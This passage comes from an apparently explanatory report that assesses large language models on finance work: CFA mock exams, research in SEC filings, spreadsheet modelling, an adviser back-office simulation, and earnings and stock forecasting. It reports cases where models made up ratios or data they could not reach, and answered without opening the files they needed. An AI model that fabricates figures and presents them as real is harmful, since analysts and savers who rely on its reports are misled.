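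A researcher could test for memorised answers by changing the figures in a question so that the old answer becomes wrong. Neither team reports such a test, but there are good reasons to think leakage does not explain the passes.

Only a very large leak of exam questions could raise a middling score to 97%. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the Level I questions without leaks and gets every leaked question right. More than nine-tenths of the paper would have to leak for it to score 97%, while a leak of a tenth would raise its score only to 64%. Contamination could easily add a few points, which is one more reason to ignore small differences between models. It could also lift a model over the pass mark if its true score were just below it.

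GPT-5's errors do not suggest that the exam papers had leaked. It missed most of the performance measurement questions but none of the 16 multiple-choice questions on private markets, although both sets came from the same AnalystPrep papers. If those papers had leaked as a whole, it should have scored high on both.

The best evidence comes from outside the CFA programme: Claude Fable 5's perfect score on a Japanese financial planning exam held after its training data ended. This does not clear any particular CFA score, but it shows that current models can do very well on finance questions that were not in their training data. (Tests of stock forecasting have a much more serious version of the problem, called look-ahead bias.)

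A milder kind of familiarity remains. Exam writers base every question on published learning outcomes, and models have probably seen thousands of similar questions. Human candidates prepare in the same way, so it would be odd to call this cheating, but it may mean that a model is better at exam-style questions than at the same problems in a messier form.

### Where the mistakes fall

Ethics made up 14% of the Level II questions that Patel and colleagues used, but 28% to 46% of each of the six newest models' mistakes. GPT-5 missed 4 of the 24 ethics questions (17%). Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 each missed 5 (21%), while Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each missed 11 (46%). None of the six missed any questions on economics or quantitative methods.

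One question that GPT-5 got wrong concerns Atul Bali, a fictional airline analyst at a broker-dealer. He and his supervisor build a computer model for their personal use in choosing portfolios. The firm's research director reviews it and says it does not meet the firm's needs. Bali and his supervisor then show it to a pension asset manager, accept an offer of money for it and disclose this to their employer. The question is whether either of them violated CFA Institute's professional standards.

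GPT-5 answered that both Bali and his supervisor had violated the standards. It cited the standards on loyalty to one's employer and on additional compensation, the second of which requires written consent before a member accepts outside payment that could conflict with the employer's interests. The two had accepted the offer before disclosing it, and GPT-5 pointed out that a research director's lack of interest is not written consent.

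According to the answer key, neither did anything wrong. They built the model in their own time, offered it to the firm, sold it only after the firm declined, and reported the sale. GPT-5 was given all of these facts, but it treated the director's refusal only as a missing consent form and did not account for the fact that a firm with no use for the model had little to lose from its sale. Patel and colleagues describe the error as applying a rule without weighing the disclosures and the order of events.

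A cautious compliance officer might make the same mistake, and Bali would lose a sale. The opposite mistake, clearing an analyst who had secretly sold his employer's own model, could do far more damage. Both mistakes lose the same mark on an exam. If a firm knows only that a model misses 17% of ethics questions, it can't tell whether the model is too strict or too lax.

The firm also cannot be sure that the figure is 17%, because the 24 questions are a small sample of the ethics questions that CFA Institute could ask. For 5 mistakes in 24 questions, the 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true error rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 9% to 40%. A model that misses 40% of such questions in the long run still has a 4% chance of missing five or fewer in a set of 24. For 11 mistakes, the interval is roughly 28% to 65%. The two ranges overlap, so part of the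 gap between Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4 may be luck. The real uncertainty is larger than these intervals indicate, because Level II questions come four to a case. The 24 questions therefore cover only six cases, and a model that misreads one case can lose several answers at once.

More questions give a more precise estimate of a model's error rate. Patel and colleagues' exams have 117 multiple-choice questions on ethics across the three levels. Gemini 3.0 Pro missed 8 of them (7%) and DeepSeek-V3.1 missed 33 (28%), and the uncertainty intervals for these two error rates no longer overlap. For whole exams the uncertainty is small. Gemini 3.0 Pro's 13 mistakes in 540 Level I questions imply an error rate between about 1% and 4%, below the 30% at which the model would fail.

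At Level III, all six models did worst on performance measurement. Each missed between 5 and 9 of the 12 questions, and together they missed 57%, compared with the 67% expected from random guessing. GPT-4, a 2023 model, missed only 4.

In one of these questions, an analyst has collected four facts about the benchmark for an account that can buy shares but not bet against them. Candidates must say which facts suggest that the benchmark is a poor one. The correct answer is only the fourth, that the account holds a smaller share than the benchmark in three securities for every two in which it holds a larger share. With a suitable benchmark, the larger holdings should outnumber the smaller ones. GPT-5 picked this fact but also the third, that the benchmark had been riskier than the account over the past month. One such month is ordinary variation, because a manager who makes active choices will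 sometimes take less risk than the benchmark.

The twelve questions come from only three cases, all from one provider, so a quirk of those cases could account for some of the errors. The six models date from 2025, and later ones may do better. But performance measurement is only 5 to 10% of the real Level III exam, so a model can pass with almost no skill in it. A pension fund would need an LLM with that skill to check on its investment managers.

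### Why human pass rates are no yardstick

In May 2026, 39% of 31,566 candidates passed Level I and 43% of 18,111 passed Level II, according to CFA Institute's *CFA® Program candidate exam results*. At Level III, 47% of 13,940 passed in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *CFA Level III Results 2026 Out At cfainstitute.org* (2026). Comparing these pass rates with a model's 97% can mislead, but InvestmentNews' *CFA Level I pass rate drops to 43%* (2025) uses its headline to contrast the 43% Level I pass rate with the models' success.

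A pass rate is the share of candidates who reached the pass mark, while a model's score is the share of questions it answered correctly. Suppose the pass mark is 65% and five candidates score 50%, 58%, 62%, 66% and 75%. The pass rate is 40%, but the average score is 62%. A model that scored 62% would do about as well as the average candidate and would fail.

Pass rates also depend on who takes the exam. CFA Institute grades candidates against a fixed standard, so in principle everybody could pass. In 1963, 268 of the 284 senior analysts who took the first CFA exam passed (94%). In August 2026, 56% of first-time candidates passed Level III, compared with 31% of those who had postponed the exam at least once.

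A fair comparison would give people and models the same mock exams under the same conditions. Neither Patel and colleagues nor Shetty and colleagues tested human candidates, and their models had advantages that no candidate gets, such as a choice of the best prompt after the exams were marked. The scores do support a comparison with the pass mark, which the newest models exceed by a wide margin.

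### What a pass signals

CFA Institute acknowledges that an exam result indicates competence only if evidence links the exam to the job. Its evidence is the practitioner surveys that shape the curriculum. The exam is meant to test what CFA Institute calls basic competence, the baseline knowledge and skill needed to do the job effectively and ethically.

This reasoning tacitly assumes that the candidate is a person. The exam does not test whether someone can find the right page in an annual report, will notice that two documents disagree, or will remember what a client said a few days earlier. It does not need to, because almost anyone who can write a passing Level III essay can do these things or will learn them at work. An LLM's abilities do not go together in the same way. GPT-5's perfect quantitative score at Level I and its failure on performance measurement, for example, would be a strange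 combination in a human candidate. A model's tested skills are therefore a less reliable guide to its untested ones.

A human pass also shows persistence. On top of the long hours of study, the three levels take three to four years to finish, according to InvestmentNews, so employers can reasonably take a pass as a sign of diligence. A model finishes in minutes and, unlike a charterholder, has no career to lose. In the tests by Shetty and colleagues, even the most expensive prompting strategy cost less than four dollars per task on average.

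When CFA Institute (2025) announced its August Level II results, Chris Wiese, who runs education there, said that a model's pass does not amount to the "contextual application, ethical orientation, or professional accountability" that charterholders need. CFA Institute has an obvious interest in saying so, but he is right about accountability. His further claim that no algorithm can replicate judgement and ethics goes well beyond what the exam results can show.

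The argument also raises doubts about the exam itself. In CFA Institute's *AI Can Pass the CFA® Exam, But It Cannot Replace Analysts* (2025), Ingrid Tierens, who heads a data strategy team at Goldman Sachs, writes that the models' success was to be expected because the exam has a well-defined body of knowledge, a standard format and plenty of similar training material. A reader named M Faraday replied by asking whether passing still means anything if it shows only that a person can do what an AI can do. Faraday added that if good analysts have other skills, that defends the analysts and not the exam. The published answer lists the work experience, references and ethics pledge that the charter also requires. This defends the charter well but largely concedes Faraday's point about the exam.

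Tierens adds that hiring managers are more likely to ask how tariff uncertainty could affect an industry's supply chain than whether investments suit a hypothetical client. That is probably true of interviews for analyst jobs, but suitability is what matters to a saver who asks a chatbot for advice, and Level III does test it.

There is a case for taking a model's pass seriously. Computing the return a retired couple needs is the same task whoever does it, so a model that gets it right on hundreds of unfamiliar cases can do it. Researchers can also measure a model's knowledge more precisely than an exam can measure a person's. A Level I candidate answers 160 scored questions once, so the score of someone near the pass mark is uncertain by about seven percentage points either way. Patel and colleagues gave each model 540 questions and could have given it thousands. A result for one version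 of a model also applies to everyone who uses that version at the same settings, whereas a candidate's pass applies only to that candidate.

A fail is even more informative. ChatGPT's 2023 model got about 40% of the Level I questions wrong, and nobody should have relied on it to value a bond. Exam scores and practical abilities have improved over the same period. CFA Institute's *Where AI Ends and Investment Judgment Begins* (2026) describes AI as passing all three levels and completing long, complex investment analyses on its own. That suggests that exam scores reflect practical ability across models in general, even if a particular model's score is a poor guide to how it will handle a particular job.

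An exam score does not support the conclusion by Patel and colleagues that reasoning models surpass the expertise required of entry-level to mid-level analysts. The pass mark corresponds to the level of someone who has only just qualified, and the exam leaves out most of that person's daily work. In a column for Investment Officer, Gertjan Verdickt describes an attempt to narrow this gap by matching questions from entry-level finance exams to 51 tasks in the industry. The matching shows which tasks a score is relevant to, though answering a question about a task is still easier than doing it.

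According to Kanokogi, AI agents doing real investment research can lose coherence over a long piece of work, overlook assumptions that contradict each other, and accept claims by a company's managers that an experienced analyst would question. An exam hardly tests for these failings, because its cases are short and the information in them is true.

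## Reading filings and building financial models

Suppose an analyst wants to know how many days of unsold stock a supermarket chain holds, how that has changed over three years and how two rivals compare. An agent given this request has to find the right documents, copy out the right figures, align them by year and company, do the calculations and write a short note, and it can make a mistake at any of these steps.

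In the United States, the documents are mostly filings, the reports that listed companies must submit to the SEC. The main ones are the annual report (form 10-K) and the quarterly report (10-Q). The SEC publishes them in EDGAR, a free database.

### From answering questions to doing the job

The older benchmarks mostly test reading. FinanceBench, from 2023, has more than 10,000 questions about filings. Lin, He and colleagues report in *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (2026) that GPT-4 Turbo's results on it were mixed and varied with how the model got the documents. *SECQUE* (2025), by a Microsoft team, has 565 expert-written questions on comparisons, ratios, risks and the conclusions an analyst would draw.

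*Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu, 2025) tests a wider range of analysts' work. Finance professionals, some with experience at banks such as Goldman Sachs, wrote its 537 questions. An easy one asks for Salesforce's revenue in one quarter. A hard one asks how much Amazon could spend on acquisitions if it used its cash and borrowed up to twice its annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA). The models could search the web and EDGAR, save pages and look up information in them.

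OpenAI's o3 had the highest average accuracy, 46.8% across nine kinds of question. It took about three minutes and $3.79 per question, while an expert took 17 minutes and cost $25.66. The actual saving is smaller, because about half of o3's answers were wrong and a user would have to check them to know which.

Scores have risen since. Vals AI, the testing company where Bigeard and Krishnan work, kept the same kinds of question in *Finance Agent v1.1*, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.37% on it in May 2026. The company then wrote a harder test, *Finance Agent v2* (2026), with 927 questions meant for a second- or third-year investment banking analyst. On June 9, 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash led with 57.86%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 56.31% and Claude Opus 4.8 with 53.92%. By August 30 the top score was 60.60%, according to AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks* (2026), a buyer's guide from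 an AI vendor.

These averages combine scores that vary widely by type of work. The table shows the best score by any model in June for some of the nine categories.

| Category | Best score | Example task |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings analysis | over 70% | Compare Rapid7's quarterly results with its earlier forecasts |
| General quantitative | over 70% | Find the difference in days of stock between Home Depot and Lowe's |
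| Disclosure analysis | mid-60s | Track how Boeing reported its divisions over three years |
| Comparables | 45–50% | Rank large US banks by capital above the regulatory minimum |
| Precedents | low 20s | Work out the prices paid, relative to earnings, in recent takeovers |
| Financial modelling | low 20s | Judge whether Ralph Lauren could justify buying Capri |

### Finding the right page

In *FinAgentBench* (2025), models were good at picking the type of filing most likely to contain an answer but much worse at picking the right passage within it.

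*Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much poor search reduces a model's accuracy on questions about company filings. The researchers cut 2,472 filings from 43 companies into passages of about 2,650 words. A model wrote 7,500 questions about them, two models screened the questions, and people then checked each one. When GPT-5 received the passages it needed, it answered 43.0% of the single-passage questions correctly. When a search program chose five passages instead, its best score was 26.2%, on a sample of 500 questions. For questions that compare companies, its score fell from 43.6% to 10.8%. In 57.6% of the questions about several companies, the search missed at least one company, so the model had to compare companies without passages about all of them.

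The program in that experiment searched once per question. Agents can read the results and search again, and the better ones do. Bigeard and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of their top performers, took about 12 turns per question and kept cross-checking after a search had succeeded. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick made fewer than two tool calls on average and sometimes tried to extract figures from documents that did not exist. GPT-4o mini made about 25 calls per question but scored 10.8%, and many of those calls repeated the same failing search.

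Models do better when the figures are already organized. Snorkel AI, a data company, had agents answer questions about 10-K filings by querying database tables and running code, and both o3 and GPT-5 scored 81%. The questions differ from those of Bigeard and colleagues, so the gap between 81% and o3's 46.8% only roughly indicates how much of the difficulty comes from finding the figures.

Models still struggle with long documents, even when they have the right one. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in August 2026, 73.19%, on questions about lengthy credit agreements, the contracts between a company and its lenders, according to Vals AI's *CorpFin* (2026). It got about a quarter of the answers wrong, though some of those errors may be due more to the questions than to the models. Vals AI has since retired the test because scores had stopped rising.

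### Copying and calculating

Analysts calculate days of stock by dividing the value of unsold stock by the yearly cost of the goods sold, then multiplying by 365. If a chain holds $2.4 billion of stock and the goods it sold that year cost $21.9 billion, it has 40 days of stock. Many analysts instead use the average of the stock at the start and end of the year. If the chain began the year with $2.0 billion, the average is $2.2 billion and the result is about 37 days. Both methods are correct, but a note that uses one for the chain and the other for its rivals is wrong. Vals AI deliberately leaves such conventions unstated in Finance Agent v2 because a trained analyst would know them.

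Some errors are cruder. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, the question required a company's current ratio, its short-term assets divided by its short-term debts. The model made up ratios instead of using the figures on the balance sheet, and its ratios moved in the opposite direction from the real one.

*Herculean* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests this step on its own with an auditing task. Companies attach a machine-readable label to each figure in a filing, and the filing specifies which figures should add up to which totals. Suppose the supermarket chain reports short-term assets of $5.1 billion, made up of $0.9 billion in cash, $0.6 billion owed by customers, $2.4 billion of inventory and $1.1 billion of other items. The agent has to report both the stated total, $5.1 billion, and its own sum, $5.0 billion. An auditor would then ask about the $0.1 billion difference. A program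 checks the format of the answer, then the stated total, then the sum, and gives credit only if all three are right.

The study paired six models with five agent frameworks (the software that plans the work, calls the tools and tracks the results) and gave all 30 pairs the same 67 cases three times. The best pair got 54.73% right, and most failures were calculation errors. The framework mattered about as much as the model. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored from 15.9% to 46.8% depending on the framework, and in one framework 59.2% of its answers failed because they were not in the required form, regardless of the figures. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 varied less, from 44% to 50%. A bank that buys one of these models but uses it with different software should therefore expect a different result.

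### Comparing companies and years

The 17 models that Jiang and colleagues tested averaged 28.8% accuracy on single-passage questions, 14.4% on questions about one company over several years and 10.1% on questions about several companies. The models were given all the relevant passages, so search failures do not explain these scores. In one comparison, a model credited the water company Cadiz with another company's improved cash position, when Cadiz's own cash had fallen. In another case, the model found the right two figures for a company's share of sales in one region, 70% and 65%, but assigned each to the wrong year. An analyst's note using that answer would describe a decline as a rise, or the reverse.

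GPT-5 did not show this drop, but the table suggests a different weakness. The three LLM judges, including GPT-5, marked an answer as correct only if it was accurate and complete. They marked accurate answers that left out something important as partial, and nearly all the remaining answers contained factual errors.

| | Single passage | Several companies | Several years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, correct | 43.0% | 43.6% | 43.5% |
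| GPT-5, factual error | 15.4% | 28.6% | 23.7% |
| Human experts, correct | 92.4% | 82.7% | 85.9% |
| Human experts, factual error | 0.7% | 2.5% | 1.6% |

GPT-5 fell short on single passages mostly because its answers were incomplete, which an analyst can fix by asking again. Its factual errors are more dangerous because an analyst is unlikely to question a figure that looks right. GPT-5 made such errors at least ten times as often as the experts. It is a 2025 model, and newer ones would probably do better.

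Fin-R1, a small model trained for finance, got 57.5% of the single-passage questions right, more than any other model tested, but only 3.3% of the questions about several companies. The researchers suspect that its training on single documents taught it to fill gaps with familiar financial patterns.

### Writing the note

Writing is where models look best. For another Herculean task, agents wrote weekly reports on Microsoft, Tesla, Apple and Nvidia, with a thesis, risks, an outlook and a rating from strong buy to strong sell. The best pair, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in a framework called OpenClaw, averaged 8.82 out of 10 for quality. Its ratings lost money on average, and across all the agents a better report did not reliably come with a better rating. (Whether any analyst's ratings should be expected to make money over a few months belongs with the evidence on forecasting.)

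Peng and colleagues had an LLM grade the reports against criteria that another LLM had written, and nobody checked the criteria by hand. They warn that an LLM judge may reward fluent writing over subtle reasoning. In Deep FinResearch Bench, a separate comparison of complete research reports, professionals scored 2.84 on a four-point scale and the best agent scored 2.31, according to AllMind.

### Building the spreadsheet

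Junior bankers spend much of their week on financial models, which are spreadsheets that turn assumptions about a company into a forecast or a valuation. Researchers now test language models on this work separately. For example, *BLUEFIN* (Kundurthy, Na and colleagues, 2026) covers building, changing and understanding finance workbooks.

The most recent figures come from Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026). Each task includes a written brief and source files, and would take a human expert at least five hours. On October 20, 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 76.67%, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 (75.94%), Claude Sonnet 5.5 (75.71%) and Google's Gemini 4 Argon (75.24%). GPT-6 Astra scored 71.70%. Fable 5.1 took about half an hour and $16 per task. Scores have risen quickly. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, from December 2025, scored 26.0%, and its successor Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 72.2%.

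Fable 5.1 scored 87% on summaries of a company's data and 70% on discounted cash flow models. A discounted cash flow model values a company by forecasting its sales, calculating profits from sales and cash from profits, and converting each future year's cash into today's money. Each row depends on the one above, so one wrong growth rate changes every figure below it, whereas a wrong figure in a summary mostly doesn't affect the others.

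When Fable 5.1 built workbooks from scratch, it passed 89% of the checks on formulas but only 64% of the checks on numerical values. A formula passes if it points to the right cells, even when one of those cells holds a wrong number.

### The adviser's back office

Advisers' assistants do a different kind of routine work, such as gathering a client's accounts, working out capital gains and arranging meetings. For a master's dissertation at the University of Edinburgh, *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows*, Milsom (2025) built a simulated office with a client database, shared files, a chat system and colleagues played by LLMs. An agent running on GPT-4o attempted 12 tasks in two versions, one with a brief request and one with a detailed request that named the files and specified the layout of the answer.

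With the brief requests, the agent completed 2 of the 12 tasks and passed 49% of the intermediate checks. With the detailed ones, it completed 4 and passed 69%. The agent seldom failed because of arithmetic. When asked to add up a client's assets, it never opened the three files that listed them and passed one of the five checks. When the request named the files, it passed all five. In other tasks it failed to log in, uploaded files incorrectly or never sent the message it had written. It sometimes made up data it could not reach.

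Detailed requests did not help GPT-4o with the three tasks that required coordination with colleagues or several systems, where it passed about 35% of the checks with or without them. The test was small, and its numbers are out of date because GPT-4o is a 2024 model. The kinds of failure are probably less dated, since Peng and colleagues saw similar ones in agents from 2026. A later version of GPT-4o did well enough to pass Patel and colleagues' mock Level III exam, where the prompt contained everything it needed.

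### How the marking changes the picture

There are three main ways to mark this work. The simplest is to compare an answer with a known figure, as in the auditing task. This takes little effort and is objective, but an answer of 37 days of stock counts as wrong if the answer key has 40, and the method doesn't work for written arguments.

Finance Agent v2 grades each answer against a rubric of weighted checks. Some checks are dealbreakers, facts so central that missing one brings the score for the question to zero. Vals AI reports both the average score with partial credit and the share of answers that pass every check. The share is consistently 11 to 13 points lower than the average, and in June it was below 46% for every model. A banker who will review the draft anyway might go by the partial-credit score, but someone who plans to forward it unread should go by the share that pass every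 check.

One of Vals AI's own examples shows how much a score depends on the checks used to mark the answer. American health insurers that spend too small a share of premiums on care must refund some of the money. The task was to work out whether the insurer Centene owed a refund for 2020 or 2025, in which year it came closer to owing one, and what share it spent. The model calculated 86.2% for 2020 and 91.9% for 2025, and concluded that Centene as a whole owed nothing and came closer in 2020. Its answer also included the points that the rules apply plan by plan and that some of Centene's plans had paid refunds, including $87.5 million in Missouri. Two of the checks required a plain statement that the company owed no refund in either year. The answer failed both and scored 60%, and under all-or-nothing marking it would score zero. If the Missouri refunds are real, an analyst who follows Centene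 might well prefer this answer to the official one.

The task format can also change how the models rank. In its Excel benchmark, Vals AI either gives the agent a template and compares each cell with an expert's financial model, or has the agent build the workbook from scratch and grades the result with a rubric. Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.6 both scored 70.8% when building from scratch. With the template, Gemini scored 79.6% and Grok 54.7%.

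Comparing scores across benchmarks is risky for the same reason. In *IPO Finance Agent*, Benhenda (2026) reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 79.8% on questions about companies preparing to go public, and compares this with the top score of 57.9% on Finance Agent v2. The two tests have different questions and rubrics, and GLM-5.2 ranks 34th of 77 models on the Excel benchmark.

The third way is to have experts compare two pieces of work and choose the better one. OpenAI's GDPval does this for many occupations, including financial analysts and personal financial advisers, by pairing a model's work with a professional's on the same task. This captures things a rubric misses, such as whether a note is pleasant to read and gets to the point. But a result of 50% would mean only that experts preferred the model's work as often as the professional's. It would not measure how many of the model's reports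 contained a wrong figure, and a well-presented report with a wrong figure can win if the expert doesn't recalculate it. Sacra's *Benchmark Limitations for Enterprise AI* adds that OpenAI itself says GDPval's tasks leave out much of the context gathering that real work requires. Agents lose many of their marks on that part of the work, so a GDPval score probably overstates how well they would do an analyst's whole job.

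### Twenty steps

The supermarket note might take 20 steps, counting each document found, figure copied and sum done. If the agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and an error at one step doesn't affect the chance of an error at another, the chance of a faultless note is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. With 50 steps, it is 36%. At 99.5% per step, the chance of getting all 20 steps right rises to 90%, so small gains in reliability make a large difference in long tasks.

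The same arithmetic explains much of the gap between exam results and analyst work. A model that gets 97% of Level I questions right will complete a task that needs 20 such answers in a row without error only 54% of the time. The drop comes from having more chances to make a mistake, not from any loss of knowledge.

In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) had agents manage a simulated company's finances for up to 132 months, ending a run if the cash ran out. Only 16% of the runs reached the end. A steady monthly risk of only 1.4% would produce that survival rate, though the real risk was surely uneven, because a bad loan in one month leads to trouble in later ones.

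Errors in real reports are not independent either. If they cluster in a few difficult filings, more reports will be faultless than the formula predicts. But a wrong figure near the start affects everything that depends on it, so the reports that do have errors may have many.

Tools eliminate some kinds of error. If 8 of the 20 steps are calculations and a calculator does them perfectly, the chance of an error-free note rises from 67% to 78%. In Vals AI's tests, the calculator is the most-used tool for most leading models. But a calculator can't correct wrong inputs, as the gap between formula and numerical marks in the Excel benchmark shows.

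Suppose a language model gets each step of a calculation right 98% of the time and its errors are independent. It will then get a 20-step calculation entirely right 67% of the time. A checker that reviews every step and corrects 80% of the errors would raise these figures to 99.6% and 92%. But if false alarms lead it to spoil one correct step in 200, the chance of getting all 20 steps right falls to 84%.

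The best checks come from outside the model. A balance sheet must balance, and customers at the start of the year plus new ones minus lost ones must equal customers at the end. A program can easily test such rules, but the tests miss consistent errors, such as using last year's accounts for every figure. Having the same model look again is less effective, as the small gain from voting in the study by Shetty and colleagues suggests. A human reviewer who traces the three or four figures behind the conclusion back to the filing is slower, but will probably catch the most important errors.

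### How far behind the exam scores

Several models from 2025 took both a mock Level III exam and the first Finance Agent test. The Level III scores for o1, o3-mini and GPT-4o come from Yao and colleagues and cover only the multiple-choice questions. The other models' scores come from Shetty and colleagues and also cover essay questions.

| Model (2025 tests) | Mock Level III | Finance Agent Benchmark |
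|---|---|---|
| o1 | 79.1% | 21.4% |
| o4-mini | 79.1% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 28.4% |
| o3-mini | 70.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70.6% | 44.3–45.9% |
| GPT-4o | 64.1% | 20.0% |

The gap ranges from about 25 to 58 points, and the models also rank differently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one of the weaker models on the exam but easily the best of these six at research. A firm choosing a research assistant by exam score would have picked o1 or o4-mini instead.

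Among the models of 2026, Claude Fable 5 allows the closest comparison between exams and analyst work. It scored at least 97% on five of the six Japanese finance exams that Sugiura and colleagues used, but 73.7% on the Excel benchmark and 56.3% on Finance Agent v2. Its scores were therefore roughly 25 points lower for building spreadsheets and 40 points lower for research in filings than on those five exams. GPT-6 Astra had a similar gap on the Excel benchmark, scoring 71.7% there and at least 96% on the same five exams.

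The size of the gap between exam scores and scores on analyst work should not be taken too literally. Vals AI made its research test harder as models improved, which keeps scores down. On the older kind of question, the best score rose from 46.8% to 64.4% in about a year, while exam scores had little room left to rise. The right target is also below 100%, since the human experts in the study by Jiang and colleagues scored 83% to 92%. Vals AI's Excel leaderboard lists 77 models and no human analyst, so it doesn't show whether a score of 77% is worse than what an associate would get after five hours of work.

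## Forecasting earnings and picking stocks

Forecasting earnings differs from answering an exam question or finding last year's unsold inventory in a filing, because the answer is not yet settled. Next year's profit depends on events that have not happened, such as a price war, so an analyst can read every figure in a filing correctly and still get the forecast wrong.

Picking shares adds another difficulty, because a share's price already reflects much of what the public knows about the company. Suppose the supermarket chain earned $1.00 a share last year and investors expect $1.10 this year. If it reports $1.05, its earnings have risen by 5%, but its shares will probably fall. Someone who correctly predicted the rise in earnings and bought the shares would then lose money. To profit, an investor has to interpret public information better than other investors do, or sooner. Earnings forecasts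 and share price forecasts therefore need separate tests.

### GPT-4 against the analysts

The best-known test of earnings forecasts is by Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024), in *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4 Turbo a company's balance sheet and income statement and asked whether earnings per share would rise or fall the following year. They left out the company's name, replaced the years with labels such as "t" and "t−1", and used the same layout for every company's accounts. The model received no text about the company or its industry.

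One prompt asked only for a prediction. The other had the model follow an analyst's routine by describing notable changes in the accounts, calculating ratios, interpreting them and then predicting a rise or a fall. The researchers compared the results with the median analyst forecast for 39,533 company-years between 1983 and 2021.

| Forecaster | Correct direction |
|---|---|
| Same direction as the year before | 49.1% |
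| Analysts, within a month of the annual results | 52.7% |
| Analysts, about three months after | 56.0% |
| Analysts, about six months after | 56.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, simple prompt | 52.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, analyst's routine | 60.4% |

GPT-4 Turbo also did better than the later analyst forecasts, which had the benefit of one or two more quarterly reports. But earnings rose in 55.5% of the company-years in the full sample, and in a similar share of those that analysts covered, so predicting a rise every time would have beaten the analysts' first forecasts, which were 52.7% accurate. GPT-4 Turbo was about five points more accurate than that simple rule.

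Analysts also forecast an amount rather than a direction, so the researchers converted each forecast into a rise or a fall. Many analysts leave out one-off items, while the researchers checked the predictions against earnings under official accounting rules. Removing the cases where the two measures moved in opposite directions did not change the result much, so this mismatch is not the main explanation.

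On the full sample of 150,678 company-years, GPT-4 Turbo got 60.3% of its forecasts right. A neural network, a statistical program that the researchers trained on the previous five years of company accounts, got 60.5%. The language model's result is impressive because it had no special training for the task, but a fund with its own forecasting program would gain little by switching to GPT-4 Turbo. A network that used both the accounts and GPT-4 Turbo's written analysis did better, at 63.2%.

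*The Promise and Peril of Generative AI* (2024) is less favourable to GPT-4 Turbo. It covers 7,114 earnings press releases that 1,000 randomly chosen companies issued in the year before and the year after the model's training data ended. The model forecast the next year's earnings per share. Its accuracy was closer to the analysts' when the figures it picked out as important were the ones they emphasise, and fell short of theirs otherwise.

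The results don't contradict each other, because Kim and colleagues supplied anonymised accounts and asked whether earnings would rise or fall, while this study supplied press releases and asked for an amount. The claim that AI beats analysts at forecasting earnings is therefore much broader than the evidence supports.

### Trading signals from 45,964 filings

*From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test and covers share prices as well as earnings. It tested 13 open-weight models on 45,964 quarterly reports filed between 2001 and 2024. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and five were specialised for finance. The study does not include the strongest commercial models.

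Each model read the section in which a company's managers discuss the quarter, typically about 6,500 words, and scored the share from −1 to 1 on how well it would do compared with the market. For each day, the researchers ranked the companies that had filed by score and by actual return, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the model put the companies in the right order, and 0 means its scores were no better than chance.

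All 13 models had a positive correlation on the day of the filing, and the highest was 0.077. A model with that correlation would put two randomly chosen companies in the right order about 53 times in 100. The result is weak, but it is unlikely to be due to chance because there were so many filings. Qwen3-32B also beat a simple statistical method trained on past returns, scoring 0.101 against 0.074 for 2013 to 2024.

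The models did better when they also received the company's rank among same-day filers on measures such as revenue growth and debt. Analysts' expectations didn't help, which makes sense if share prices already reflected them.

Investors could not have traded on some of this signal. The filing-day return runs from one market close to the next, so for a report published at two in the afternoon it includes price changes from before the report was public. The next day's return is a fairer test, and Qwen3-32B's correlation with it was 0.039, down from 0.076 on the filing day. The highest-scored fifth of shares beat the lowest-scored fifth by at most 0.76 percentage points on the filing day, before trading costs.

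Wang and colleagues also asked the models to forecast the next quarter's earnings per share. The forecasts were slightly more pessimistic than the analysts', and 41% of them fell between the lowest and the highest analyst forecast. The strongest models were closer to the reported figure than the median analyst in 40 to 43% of cases. When the models had to start from the analysts' average and adjust it, more of their forecasts fell within the analysts' range, but the average error grew.

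### A forecaster that has read the answer

Most of these tests ask models to predict events that their training text already describes. Suppose a researcher takes a model trained on text up to 2024, gives it the news from January 2022 and asks whether American shares will rise that year. Shares fell by about a fifth, and the training text contains thousands of articles about the fall, the rise in interest rates behind it and the oil companies whose shares went up anyway. The model answers that shares will fall and recommends oil companies, and the test counts this as a successful forecast. Nobody could have made money from it, because the model did not exist in January 2022.

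Look-ahead bias is the error of testing a forecast on a period whose outcome the forecaster already knows. It can occur even when the researcher supplies only documents from before the forecast date, because the model's training data can include later information. A slight preference for companies that later got a lot of good press is enough to make a trading strategy look profitable, even if the model doesn't recall any particular price.

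Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, measured how much a model can recall. They asked GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, for economic figures and share prices on particular dates and gave it no other information.

| Question to GPT-4o | Before October 2023 | From October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily close of the S&P 500 share index, average error | 0.6% | 16.9% |
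| Whether the index rose or fell that day | 80.6% correct | 45.7% correct |
| US unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Month and year of a day's *Wall Street Journal* front-page headlines | 90.4% correct | 20.7% correct |

When GPT-4o was given the index's closing levels on the two previous days, it predicted the direction of the index correctly 81% of the time before the cutoff and 54% after it. Its average error rose only from 0.5% to 0.6%. That small error is weak evidence of skill, because the index seldom moves much in a day and repeating the previous day's level would also give a small error. A trader needs the correct direction.

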